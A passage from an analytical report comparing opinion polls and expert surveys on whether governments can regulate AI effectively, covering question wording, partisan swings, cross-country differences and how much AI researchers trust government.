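| Australia | 14% | 65% | 46% | +19 | Online panel |
| United States | 8% | 44% | 31% | +13 | Online panel, some by phone |
| Spain | 19% | 55% | 55% | 0 | Phone |
| Italy | 16% | 37% | 50% | −13 | Phone |
| Mexico | 19% | 50% | 67% | −17 | Face to face |
| Argentina | 13% | 33% | 61% | −28 | Face to face |

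The two polls don't agree on which countries are more trusting. Across the 21 countries, the correlation between their results is about 0.3, where 1 would mean that the results lined up perfectly and 0 would mean that a country's figure in one poll gave no clue to its figure in the other. Without India and Indonesia, the correlation is roughly zero. For example, Germans trust their government more than Italians do in the other poll, but not in the Ipsos poll.

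These gaps are too large to be due to chance. Ipsos says its results are accurate to within 3.5 percentage points for a sample of 1,000, as in the United States, and 5 points for a sample of 500, as in Argentina.

Timing doesn't explain the American gap either, because Pew surveyed Americans during the same two weeks as Ipsos. It could matter elsewhere, since Pew's fieldwork abroad lasted almost four months. Germans, for example, voted out their government in February 2025.

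The treatment of undecided people also makes little difference to the gap between the polls. Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, and 9% of Americans chose it. In the Ipsos poll, 11% of Americans neither agreed nor disagreed. Without these people, trust is 48% in the Pew poll and 35% in the Ipsos poll, a gap about as wide as before. In Germany, leaving them out widens the gap from 21 points to 24.

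The answer scales better explain the gap. Pew counts "some trust" as trust, while Ipsos asked people whether they agreed that they trust the government. An Australian who trusts regulators a little could choose "some trust" and still disagree with Ipsos's statement. In Pew's poll, 14% of Australians had a lot of trust and 51% had some. If two in five people with "some trust" disagreed with Ipsos's statement, that alone would produce nearly the whole gap in Australia, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States. But two in five may be too many, because Ipsos also let people agree without agreeing strongly. The scales also can't fully explain the gap in India, where the 71% with a lot of trust in Pew's poll already exceeds Ipsos's total. The likelier reason there is that Ipsos interviewed only city dwellers.

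The polls also asked about different things, Ipsos about "the government" and Pew about the country. People may take "Germany" to include its courts, civil servants and universities, but "the government of Germany" to mean the politicians now in office.

Pew's American polls give some evidence that this matters. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 67% of 5,119 American adults polled in February 2026 had little or no confidence in the U.S. government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% when Pew last asked, in 2024. But in March 2025, only 47% told Pew that they had little or no trust in the United States to do it. All three polls used "effectively" and drew their American samples from the same panel, so neither that word nor the method of recruitment can explain the difference. The "not sure" option can't explain it either, because counting all 9% who chose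 it as distrustful would raise the 2025 figure only to 56%.

It seems more likely that the three figures differ because of the questions' wording than because Americans became much more trusting and then much less so, though a new president did take office in January 2025. Many people may trust "the United States" but lack confidence in "the U.S. government", and they may also interpret "trust" and "confidence" differently. A chart joining the three figures would show distrust falling by 15 points and then rising by 20, but most of that change might not be real.

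Ipsos's word, "responsibly", concerns motives as well as skill, while Pew's word, "effectively", is mainly about results. People who think officials are honest but bad with technology might answer yes to Ipsos and no to Pew, and those who think officials are competent but too close to the companies might do the reverse. Which group is larger is hard to guess and may vary by country.

People often give more agreeable answers to a live interviewer than online, which might have raised Pew's figures in Germany, Canada and the Netherlands. But the gaps between Pew's and Ipsos's figures are also large in Australia and the United States, where Pew relied mostly on online panels. In Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, people interviewed face to face expressed less trust than people who answered Ipsos online.

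Ipsos's samples in Brazil and Mexico lean toward better-off people, which may partly explain the gaps there. Ipsos considers its samples in Argentina and Italy representative, so the gaps in those countries need another explanation. One possibility is that some people agree with whatever statement a pollster shows them, which would inflate Ipsos's figures. A crude check is to add the share who told Ipsos that AI products make them nervous to the share who said the products make them excited, since people who habitually agree would accept both statements. The total is 119% in Mexico and 102% in the United States, but only 89% in Argentina and 93% in Italy. The habit may have raised the Mexican figure, but there is no sign of it in Argentina or Italy, and the Argentine gap remains unexplained.

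A pollster could settle much of this cheaply by randomly splitting one national sample and giving each half a different wording. Until then, the safest conclusions are those that hold in both polls. Trust is low in Japan and in the United States, which ranked last of 30 countries in the Ipsos poll and twentieth of 25 in Pew's. It is high in Indonesia and India, though the doubts already mentioned about what Indians were answering still apply. For most other countries, a percentage is hard to interpret without the wording of the question.

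### Wanting more rules from a government they doubt

Other polls suggest that most Americans want the government to do more to regulate AI, despite their low confidence in it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania polled 1,330 adult citizens from the day Pew's February 2026 poll began until 20 March. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% about the right amount, and 8% too much. The margin of error was 3.5 points.

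About two-thirds of Americans doubted that the government could regulate AI effectively, and about two-thirds thought it should have done more. If both polls are accurate, at least 32% of Americans held both views, because the two shares, 67% and 65%, add up to 132%. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 44% would have held both.

The two views are compatible, especially for people who also distrust AI companies, since they may prefer clumsy rules to none. Pew Research Center found that 59% had little or no confidence in U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

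People may also be expressing the same complaint in their answers to both questions. A person who thinks Congress has neglected AI has grounds to doubt that the government regulates it effectively. The 67% would then partly reflect people's judgment of what the government has done so far. It would be weaker evidence that they think officials would do badly if they tried, and weaker still about how officials would respond to an emergency. The total also doesn't show that Democrats became less confident after 2024 while Republicans became more confident.

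Some Americans lack confidence because they expect the rules to be too strict, but they seem to be a minority. In a 2025 survey by the Civic Health and Institutions Project, a research group that polls all 50 states, 41% expected federal regulation of AI not to go far enough and 27% expected it to go too far, as Stanford HAI reports. By contrast, only 8% in the Annenberg poll thought the government had already done too much. Many people evidently think there is little regulation now but fear there will be too much later.

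The fifty-state survey also didn't offer an option for people who expect the government to get regulation about right. About a third chose "not sure", and some of them may have held that view. The Annenberg poll did offer a middle option, and 26% chose it. Leaving that option out makes a public look more dissatisfied, or at least more confused, than it is.

Demand for regulation also looks weaker when a question makes people choose between regulation and other benefits. An Ipsos survey for Google, which Stanford HAI also reports, asked whether it was more important to use AI innovation to advance science, medicine and other fields or to use regulation to protect industries that AI may affect. Across all the countries, 58% chose innovation and 41% chose regulation. In the US, the split was 53% to 44%. Protecting industries is only one purpose of regulation and is very different from preventing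 a disaster, so this doesn't refute the Annenberg result. Someone who wants strict safety tests but doesn't care whether AI puts travel agents out of business would have chosen innovation. But the survey suggests that some of the 65% would change their minds if a particular rule threatened something they valued.

People who distrust the government may also want AI regulated, but not by politicians. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Americans most trust independent experts, outside both the government and the AI industry, to regulate AI. Navigator, a progressive polling group, found in October that 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. But independent experts can't compel a company to do anything unless a government gives them the power or enforces their decisions, so people who prefer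 experts still depend on the government.

A slight majority (52%) in the Annenberg Public Policy Center poll wanted the federal government, rather than the states, to take the lead on AI. Low confidence in the federal government evidently doesn't always come with greater confidence in state governments.

Demand for regulation stayed high through the autumn of 2026. Navigator's 66% was up six points from December 2025. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) describes a survey by a University of Southern California research center that found majority support for more regulation of both AI and data centers, and distrust of big technology companies among members of both parties. These polls came after the AI incidents of July and August 2026. The Ipsos and Pew confidence figures came earlier, so they can't show whether people who read about the incidents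 lost faith in the government for letting them happen or gained some when officials reacted.

### Trust to do what, exactly?

The questions in the confidence polls are about AI in general, which is the polls' most serious weakness for someone interested in AI risk. Two questions before the one on trust, Pew's international questionnaire described AI as designed to learn human tasks, "for instance recognizing speech or pictures". A Dutch respondent who then said they trusted the Netherlands to regulate AI effectively might have been thinking of face recognition in shops. Ipsos left respondents to decide what regulating AI responsibly meant.

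Respondents probably had ordinary concerns in mind. In February 2026, 71% of Americans told Pew Research Center that they expected AI to make their personal information less secure. A person with that worry who lacks confidence in the government may simply expect it to protect privacy poorly.

How much people trust a government to handle ordinary AI problems is a weak guide to how much they would trust it in a catastrophe. Someone may think Congress is hopeless at regulating chatbots but still expect the armed forces to act quickly if an AI system attacked the power grid. Someone else may be satisfied with how officials deal with AI scams but doubt that they could recognize a new kind of danger. A national figure of 31% or 44% covers both kinds of people and doesn't show which is more common.

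*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a Quinnipiac University poll from autumn 2026, reports that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival and that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Neither figure measures whether people expect the government to keep them safe. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, noted that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. So even respondents who take the threat to survival seriously may be thinking of human criminals when they ask for regulation.

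In a poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organization at the University of Chicago, about eight in ten Americans said the government should prioritize keeping AI under human control, and about as many said it should prioritize protecting American workers (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Here people did respond to something like loss of control, but again they said only what they wanted the government to do. Few people would be expected to oppose human control, and the similar support for protecting workers makes it hard to tell how much importance people give to loss of control when the government has to choose between the two.

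Of these polls, one that Reuters and Ipsos published in October 2026 comes closest to measuring confidence in how the government handles AI risk. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports that most American voters thought President Trump's administration and Congress were not taking the risks of AI seriously enough, and wanted new regulations. Officials would need to pay attention to the risks to prevent a catastrophe, but this result concerns only the politicians now in office and "the risks of AI" as a whole, which could have meant unemployment or extinction. A voter could also think officials are not taking the risks seriously enough and still expect the government to respond forcefully once people had died, as many governments did with COVID-19.

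A poll on the harder question would have to name a specific danger and what the government would have to do about it. It could ask, for example, "If an AI system escaped human control, how confident are you that the U.S. government would stop it before it killed many people?" A separate question could ask whether the government would prevent such an escape. Many people would have little basis for an answer, so the pollster should offer "not sure" and report how many chose it.

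## What makes people more or less confident in government

Between 2024 and February 2026, Americans overall became slightly less confident that their government could regulate AI effectively, but the two parties moved in opposite directions. The table, from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, gives the shares with little or no confidence. Each party includes independents who lean toward it.

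| Little or no confidence in | Party | 2024 | February 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | Democrats | 54% | 74% | +20 |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | Republicans | 70% | 61% | −9 |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Democrats | 59% | 65% | +6 |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Republicans | 60% | 53% | −7 |

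### The parties trade places

Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to lack confidence in the government in 2024, and 13 points less likely in 2026. Between those years, a Republican president replaced a Democratic one, and the gap swung by 29 points. News about AI or regulators' skill would more likely have moved both parties the same way, so many people were probably expressing a view of who was in power.

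Suppose losing the presidency adds x points to the share of a party's supporters who lack confidence, winning it subtracts x points, and everything else adds y points in both parties. Then y + x = 20 and y − x = −9, so x is 14.5 and y is 5.5. On these assumptions, the change of president had more than twice the effect of everything else combined. They also imply that if a Democrat took office in 2029 and nothing else changed, about 60% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans would lack confidence.

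Party doesn't explain why confidence is so low to begin with. Most people lacked confidence even when their own party held the presidency.

The swing also doesn't prove that people were just backing their own side, because AI policy changed along with the president. The Washington Times (2026) notes that the new administration focused on deregulation, infrastructure and national competitiveness, and reversed earlier federal oversight. A Democrat who valued that oversight had good reason to lose confidence, and a Republican who found it stifling had good reason to gain it, whatever they thought of the president.

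But the gap opened very early. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that in March 2025, two months after the inauguration, 56% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans already had little or no trust in the United States to regulate AI. The question was worded differently, so the levels aren't comparable with those in the table, but the 18-point gap was at least as wide as the one a year later. President Trump had revoked Biden's AI order by then, though few voters are likely to have noticed.

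Trump's AI policy also doesn't easily explain why Democrats lost confidence. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports that Democrats, independents and Republicans were about equally likely to tell Annenberg pollsters in early 2026 that the government had done too little about AI. If Democrats had lost confidence mainly because Trump's rules were too weak, they should have been much more likely than Republicans to give that answer. Republicans may have been blaming Congress or the previous president, but party loyalty is a simpler explanation for the Democrats' loss of confidence.

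A broader partisan split over AI itself may account for some of the swing. The election didn't change who runs the AI companies, yet the partisan gap in confidence in them swung by 13 points in the same direction. The Washington Times reports a similar change in an Axios Harris poll, in which the parties viewed AI companies about equally well in 2024 but very differently two years later. Between 2023 and June 2025, the share of Republicans more concerned than excited about AI fell from 59% to 50%, while among Democrats it rose from 46% to 51%. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff observe in *How New Issues Become Polarized* that early AI policymaking in the United States had appeared bipartisan. If people now associate AI with one party, they may judge both the companies and the regulators by their view of that party.

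Some people also changed parties between the two surveys. If voters who distrust government switched from the Republicans to the Democrats, the figures would have moved in this direction without anyone changing their mind about AI.

### Liking the government, and liking AI

Poushter and colleagues found that, as in the United States, supporters of the governing party in most of the 25 countries Pew surveyed in 2025 were more likely than other people to trust their country to regulate AI. Both groups in each country were judging the same policies at about the same time, so a change of policy can't explain the difference. Supporters might still be more trusting because they like what their party is doing about AI. In a handful of countries, people who don't support the governing party were less likely to answer, which makes the comparison there less reliable.

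Few people know much about another country's AI rules, so their answers about foreign governments give a cleaner test of whether broader attitudes shape trust. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* reports that in every country surveyed outside the United States, people who liked the United States were more likely to trust it to regulate AI. In Turkey, 57% of those with a favorable view of the United States trusted it on AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavorable view. In Poland, 61% of people who liked the European Union trusted it on AI, compared with 17% of those who didn't. Trust also varied with ideology. Among Australians, 53% on the right trusted the United States on AI, compared with 15% on the left.

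Someone who thinks a country is badly run has some reason to expect it to regulate AI badly. But that expectation adds little information about AI regulation beyond the person's general opinion of the country.

In 19 of the 25 countries, people who were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life were also more likely to trust their own country to regulate it than those who were more concerned than excited. The gap was largest in Greece, at 35 points (51% of the excited group trusted their country, compared with 16% of the concerned group), and smallest in Indonesia, at 12 points. The median gap among the 19 was 23 points. The United States wasn't one of the 19, so party predicts much better than excitement whether Americans trust their country to regulate AI.

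These gaps could arise because excitement makes people overlook weak regulation, because trust in regulators makes AI seem less frightening, or because something else affects both. Age may be one such factor in Greece, where 59% of people over 50 but only 18% of those under 35 were mainly concerned about AI. The 35-point gap isn't adjusted for age, so part of it may be a difference between older and younger Greeks.

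People excited about AI also tend to have more trust in the European Union, the United States and China. In Greece, 62% of excited people trusted the EU on AI, compared with 30% of those who were mainly concerned. In Brazil, 58% and 30% trusted the United States, and in Mexico, 56% and 32% trusted China. A hopeful outlook, on AI or on life in general, explains this better than good regulation at home, which wouldn't explain why excited Mexicans trust China more.

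### Nervous countries and nervous people

Across the 30 countries in Ipsos's 2025 poll, the share of people who trust their government to regulate AI is practically unrelated to the share whom AI products make nervous, with a correlation of about 0.04. This gives little support to Ipsos's suggestion that low trust in the US government could account for some of Americans' nervousness about AI, though the idea sounds plausible, since people might worry more about a technology if they think nobody is controlling it.

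India and Japan show why. Indians were among both the most trusting (65%) and the most nervous (65%). The Japanese had about as little trust as Americans, but only 29% were nervous, the lowest share in the poll, compared with 64% of Americans. Without Japan, the correlation is about −0.15, which is still weak but in the direction Ipsos suggested.

Excitement predicts trust much better, with a correlation of about 0.71 across the same countries. This probably isn't mainly because people in some countries are more inclined to agree with pollsters' statements, since that would also make trust rise with nervousness. But the skewed online samples in many of the most trusting countries may have raised both the excitement and trust figures there. Ipsos also found that the most excited countries tend to be those that most expect AI to help their economies.

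None of this shows whether nervous people trust the government less than calm people do. Suppose that 60% of people are nervous in each of two countries. In the first, 72% of nervous people and 92% of calm people trust the government, so 80% do overall. In the second, the figures are 32% and 52%, or 40% overall. Nervous people are 20 points less trusting in each country, but comparing the national averages would suggest that nervousness is unrelated to trust, because the countries are equally nervous and one is twice as trusting. The mistake of inferring individual relationships from group averages is called the ecological fallacy.

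The mistake is easy to make with real data on AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, surveyed people in 33 member countries in 2025. Its *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that people who trust their government tend to be more hopeful about its use of AI, but that high-trust countries aren't necessarily more hopeful than low-trust ones. Someone who looked only at national averages would have missed the link between trust and hope.

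### Is doubt about AI rules just doubt about government?

The OECD survey also asked how likely people thought it was that their government would appropriately regulate new technologies, with AI as the example. On average, 42% thought it likely, from 26% in Latvia to 60% in Switzerland. OECD's *Views of government decision making on complex policy issues and trust* (2026) compares this with confidence on other matters:

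- 51% thought government institutions would be ready to protect lives in a large emergency;
- 41% expected proper support for people in an economic crisis;
- 38% were confident that their country would cut greenhouse gas emissions over the next ten years;
- 34% were confident that the government balances the interests of current and future generations.

AI regulation sits in the middle of this list, so people don't seem to regard it as an especially hopeless task. In South Korea, the share of people who expected appropriate regulation of new technology rose by 12 points between 2023 and 2025, the largest rise in any of the countries. But the share who thought government decisions would draw on the best evidence also rose, by 11 points, and the share who expected the government to change an unpopular policy rose by more than 10 points. South Koreans seem to have gained confidence in their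 government generally, more than in its technology rules specifically.

The OECD used a regression to compare such influences among individuals. A regression estimates how much a result differs between people who differ in one respect but are alike in the others that the researchers measured. Here the result was how many of six benefits, such as cheaper services and fair treatment, people expected from the government's own use of AI. People who expected appropriate regulation of new technologies were confident of 0.75 more benefits than similar people who didn't, the largest difference for any opinion about government. The difference was 0.40 for confidence that the government balances the interests of different generations, and 0.39 for confidence that the country would cut greenhouse gas emissions.

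A belief about carbon emissions has no technical bearing on the use of AI in a tax office. The OECD suggests that people may be judging government less by its performance on each issue than by whether it can handle complicated problems at all. But a regression can't establish which belief came first, and this one includes confidence in regulation as a possible cause, not as the outcome. The same respondents also answered questions about emergencies, lobbying, evidence and trust in national government, so researchers could rerun the analysis with confidence in technology regulation as the outcome.

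Knowing about AI made nearly as much difference. People who thought they could explain AI to others were confident of 0.74 more outcomes than those who didn't know what it was. Again, this concerns how governments use AI. Knowledge may not have the same effect on confidence in regulation, because learning more might show people the weaknesses of the rules. The national figures from Poushter and colleagues don't suggest that better-informed countries are more trusting. The Japanese were the most likely to have heard a lot about AI (53%) and Kenyans the least likely (12%), but more Kenyans than Japanese trusted their own country to regulate it.

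Other regressions concern support for regulation rather than confidence in it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) analyzes 14,239 observations of people's regulatory preferences. In its two sets of estimates, high knowledge of AI has coefficients of 0.26 and 0.52, both statistically significant, while high trust in government has coefficients of 0.12 and 0.08, neither statistically significant. Trust could still have a modest effect, but these results fit the earlier finding that many people want rules from a government they doubt. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans, also treats trust in the government to regulate AI as a possible cause, in this case of support for slowing AI development and banning certain advanced systems. It wasn't designed to find out where that trust comes from.

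### What experiments have tested

Survey experiments are better at finding causes. Researchers randomly assign people to groups, give each group different information, and then ask everyone the same question. Random assignment should make the groups alike in party, age and outlook, so a clear difference in their answers is probably due to the information.

The closest study to this subject, *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), asked 1,198 people to consider the use of AI in bail cases. One group got a positive account of it. Others got an account that stressed one of three worries, which were that the government would come to depend on the AI, that people couldn't assess its decisions, or that they couldn't contest them. Average trust in government was 3.26 among people who got none of these accounts. The positive account raised it by 0.38, while the worry about dependence lowered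 it by 0.57, the one about assessing decisions by 0.51, and the one about contesting them by 0.41.

A short description of AI can therefore change how much people trust the government, at least for a few minutes. The effects are clear, but which description people were given explains only about 6% of the variation in their trust. The rest comes from differences that the experiment didn't create.

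The positive account also made people feel more strongly that they were losing control over government decisions, by 0.43 from an average of 4.21, although the three worrying accounts raised that feeling by 1.0 to 1.2. People can evidently trust a government more while feeling that they have less say over it.

Bail decisions differ from AI regulation because the government itself creates the risk when a court system adopts AI, so a frightening description naturally makes it look worse. When a company builds a dangerous system, the government is supposed to protect people from it. A frightening description might then lower confidence because the job looks harder, or raise it because people expect officials to take a serious threat seriously. We can't tell which from the experiment. Schiff, Schiff and colleagues also studied a government that uses AI, for policing, in *Institutional factors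 driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*.

There doesn't appear to be a published experiment that tests any of the following with confidence in AI regulation as the outcome:

- telling people that a given AI rule came from a Democratic or a Republican president;
- describing AI as a threat to privacy, to jobs or to human survival;
- telling people how earlier regulation of a dangerous technology turned out.

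The first would do much to separate the effect of party loyalty from that of policy, because everyone would be judging the same rule. None would be very expensive. A pollster would need roughly 1,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in confidence.

### Skill, motives and outlook

People can doubt that a government is able to regulate AI, doubt that it wants to do so in the public interest, or be pessimistic about governments and technology in general. The strongest evidence is for influences that have little to do with a government's ability. In many countries, trust varies widely with how excited people are about AI and how much they like the country in question, and both mostly reflect a person's general outlook.

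The party effect is harder to classify. The US government's expertise can't have changed much in the two months before the March 2025 survey, so judgments of its skill probably don't explain the party gap that already existed then. Democrats may have doubted the new administration's motives, or disliked it and answered accordingly. By February 2026 the administration had been in office for a year, and doubts about its skill could have played a larger part.

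Motives seem to matter for trust in government generally. The OECD found that only 39% of people expected their government to change a policy that most people opposed, and that only a modest share believed in the integrity of politicians. According to OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026), people who feel they have a say in what the government does are much more likely to trust it, but only 31% feel they have a say. It is reasonable to guess that the same doubts lower confidence in AI regulation, but these results don't test that.

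Skill has the least evidence behind it, partly because pollsters seldom ask about it separately. The closest measure is the OECD's question about emergencies, on which people were more confident than on any of the slower problems. Yet people who expected good protection in an emergency were only about 2 percentage points more likely to trust the national government than otherwise similar people. The difference was 4.2 points for those who thought it balanced the interests of different generations fairly, and 6.0 points for those who thought it relied on evidence. Apparently, many people believe their government could rescue them from a disaster but don't trust it much in general.

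## What AI experts think of government's ability to regulate

AI experts are far more hopeful about AI than other Americans, but only slightly more confident that their government can regulate it. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports two surveys from 2024, one in August of 5,410 American adults and one from August to October of 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. Among the experts, 53% had little or no confidence that the US government would regulate AI effectively, compared with 62% of the public.

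| Answer | AI experts | Public | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% | +39 |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% | +36 |
| AI is extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans in the next 20 years | 20% | 35% | −15 |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% | −9 |
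| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% | −4 |
| More concerned that the government will not go far enough in regulating AI | 56% | 58% | −2 |
| More concerned that the government will go too far | 28% | 21% | +7 |

The 9-point gap in confidence comes mostly from people with no confidence at all, who made up 21% of the public but 9% of the experts. The answer "not too much" was slightly more common among experts (44%) than among the public (41%).

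The experts' extra confidence may reflect their excitement about AI more than their knowledge of it. In 19 other countries, people who were mainly excited about AI were a median of 23 points more likely to trust their own country to regulate it than people who were mainly concerned. The American experts were 36 points more likely than the public to be mainly excited, and 36 points less likely to be mainly concerned. If excitement made as much difference in the United States, it would make the experts about 8 points more trusting than the public (0.36 × 23), which is close to the actual gap. This is only a rough check, since excitement seems to matter less in the United States. The experts also differed from the public in gender and education, since 74% were men and 86% had postgraduate education.

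The question about whether the government will go too far or not far enough in regulating AI mixes what people want with what they expect. Someone who wants strict rules and is sure they are coming has no reason to worry that the government won't go far enough. The results also don't show that a typical expert both fears weak rules (56%) and lacks confidence in the government (53%), because as few as 9% of the experts might hold both views.

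### The reasons experts gave

Interviewers also spoke to 30 of the experts for about half an hour each. One expert at a university had watched congressional hearings on AI and concluded that the legislators "don't understand it at all". This expert thought regulation was very important, but doubted the government could bring in enough specialists to do it well. An expert at a nonprofit thought too much regulation would leave the United States behind, but that having no guardrails at all seemed "wild". Another, at a company, thought responsibility didn't count for much when companies decided what to build and how fast to release it.

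Pew Research Center chose the interviewees to balance race and gender, and picked quotations to illustrate common themes, so the interviews can't show how many experts share any of these views. But they include a specific doubt about the government's skill, which polls of the public mostly lack.

The university expert's doubt about government hiring is better founded than the criticism based on hearings. Anyone can watch a hearing, though it takes some knowledge of AI to tell a confused question from a simple one. Hearings are also a poor sample of what a government knows, because legislators' staff and agency officials do much of the detailed work on rules. On hiring, AI experts know what their colleagues earn and whether many of them would take a government job. Only 2% of the experts in the survey, or about 20 people, worked for a government, compared with 21% who worked for private companies.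 Those figures fit the doubt about hiring, though the survey wasn't designed to measure where AI experts work.

### Who counted as an expert

To find experts, Pew Research Center listed people who had presented or published at any of 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. Some of the conferences were large research meetings, such as NeurIPS, a leading one in machine learning. Others dealt with finance, health care, ethics or the use of AI in government. An "expert" could therefore be an engineer, a business speaker or a social scientist. Two-thirds of the experts worked at colleges or universities, and 40% were students.

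This method leaves out experts abroad and many people who build AI systems but don't publish or give talks, perhaps because their employers keep the work secret. Among the experts who did answer, 48% of those at companies lacked confidence in the government, compared with 56% of academics. That 8-point gap is about as large as chance could produce between random samples of these sizes. Surveying more company staff like these would therefore have changed the overall result only a little, but staff who never appear at conferences may think differently.

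The most serious gap is that too few of the experts were government employees for their answers to be reported separately. We therefore can't tell whether AI experts become more or less confident in the government after working in it.

Also, only about 13% of the 7,933 people the pollsters emailed completed the survey, many probably after the offer of a $25 gift card. Of those who responded, 53% lacked confidence in the government. If only 43% of the others did, the figure for everyone emailed would be 44%. There is no particular reason to think the others were more confident, but the survey can't rule it out. The published margin of error, 3.1 points, doesn't account for this possibility.

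The survey closed on 31 October 2024, five days before Donald Trump was elected to a second term. The experts were therefore judging the government under President Biden. The interviews continued until 26 November, so some interviewees may have had the next administration in mind.

The change of president makes the 53% a poor guide to what experts think now. Among the public, the share lacking confidence later rose by 20 points for Democrats and fell by 9 points for Republicans. As an illustration, if three-quarters of the experts leaned Democratic, the rest leaned Republican, and each group shifted as much as members of the public in the same party, the share of experts lacking confidence would have risen to about 66%.

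### Which institutions AI researchers trust

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers from around the world. They rated how much they would trust various organizations to shape advanced AI in the public's best interests, from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal of trust).

AI researchers gave their highest ratings to scientific associations and intergovernmental research organizations, which averaged above 2. The European Union got 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74, while the US and Chinese governments and the armed forces got relatively low ratings. The American public rated the US military among the most trustworthy organizations. Since the two groups can evidently disagree sharply about institutions, their similar doubts about the US government in 2024 are more notable.

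The 2019 question told researchers to suppose that each organization was already in a position to shape AI. Zhang and colleagues deliberately asked about good intentions, not ability, so a researcher could trust the United Nations' motives and still expect it to achieve nothing. The results are not comparable with answers about regulating "effectively". They also describe opinion several years before chatbots became popular.

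In the summer of 2023, Axios' *Exclusive survey* (2023) asked 213 computer science professors at leading American universities who should regulate AI. A new federal agency was the most popular answer, at 37%, followed by a global organization or treaty at 22%. Only 16% chose Congress, 4% the White House and 3% the private sector. The survey measured preferences, so it doesn't show how well the professors expected any of these bodies to perform. Many of them seem to have preferred institutions that didn't exist yet and so had no record of failure. Congress, which few of them chose, would also have to create a new federal agency and decide its powers.

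*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a much larger survey from University College London, analyzed 4,260 responses from researchers in at least 92 countries. It doesn't report a question about trust in government, but two-thirds of the researchers agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world impacts, and a majority thought the technology industry had too much say in setting research priorities. Many researchers evidently don't want to leave AI entirely to companies, but that doesn't mean they trust governments. An earlier report on the same survey, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), adds that the public and researchers differ on who should make sure people use AI safely.

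When the London team asked researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI, only 4% of the answers concerned regulation, whether too little, too much or badly designed. A researcher could think regulators are hopeless and still worry more about criminals using AI, the most common answer at about 11%, so the low share for regulation doesn't show that researchers have confidence in regulators.

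O'Donovan's team did its fieldwork in June and July 2024, though the paper appeared in 2026. So none of these surveys of researchers covers the administration that took office in January 2025 or the AI incidents of July and August 2026.

### Does technical knowledge help in judging a government?

Zhang and colleagues argue that people close to the technology are well placed to spot new risks and find technical solutions. They point out that expert communities helped develop norms for managing nuclear weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals. AI researchers can also often tell when a rule won't work. For example, someone who builds AI models is likely to notice before a legislator does that a limit on training no longer covers the most capable systems.

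Researchers also know how their colleagues might react to government decisions. In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, a computer vision project for the US Department of Defense. In the 2019 survey, 31% of researchers said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organization decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. A government that needs technical staff or the cooperation of AI companies depends partly on people like these, so their expectations draw on some information that political scientists may lack.

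But whether a government handles AI well depends heavily on things unrelated to AI, such as whether legislators can find a majority, whether agencies can get budgets, and whether courts strike the rules down. Knowing how to train a neural network doesn't help anyone predict those things. Axios warned that the answers of the professors it surveyed might reflect their understanding of technology more than any expertise in politics.

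Research in the sociology of technology suggests that the people closest to a technology tend to be more uncertain about it than people one step removed, who don't see all the difficulties. O'Donovan and colleagues use this idea to explain researchers' views of AI, and criticize surveys that treat researchers as if they had special access to the future. But AI experts are themselves one step removed from government, so the same idea gives a reason to doubt their judgment of it. Only 3% of the experts in the 2024 American survey were unsure how much confidence they had in the government, compared with 9% of the public. That could be a sign of overconfidence, but experts may simply be more used to giving opinions about AI.

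Self-interest could also distort experts' judgment. Among academics, 60% lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of company experts. The company experts may know more about how their employers behave, or they may be making excuses for them. The two groups' views of the government were much closer, so where respondents worked doesn't seem to have affected those views much.

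Experts in the survey were less likely than the public to expect AI to cause major harm to humans, yet most of them still doubted the government. This suggests that their doubts are more about the government than about the size of the danger. It is also evidence against one possible reason for experts to be less confident than the public, that they think AI is harder to control than most people realize. However, many experts, like the public, were probably thinking of everyday problems such as misinformation rather than losing control of AI.

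Checking the experts' past accuracy can't settle the matter, because events can't prove "little confidence" right or wrong the way they can a probability forecast.

AI experts' doubts probably deserve the most weight on whether officials will recognize a dangerous system and whether a proposed rule suits the risk, since both depend on understanding the technology. Their doubts about enforcement deserve some weight, since they know, for example, how easily people can copy a model once its parameters are public. AI experts have no obvious advantage over anyone else who follows politics in predicting whether a government will act in time, and people who have worked in government, such as officials and national security practitioners, are likely to know more.

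## Surveys of officials and legislators

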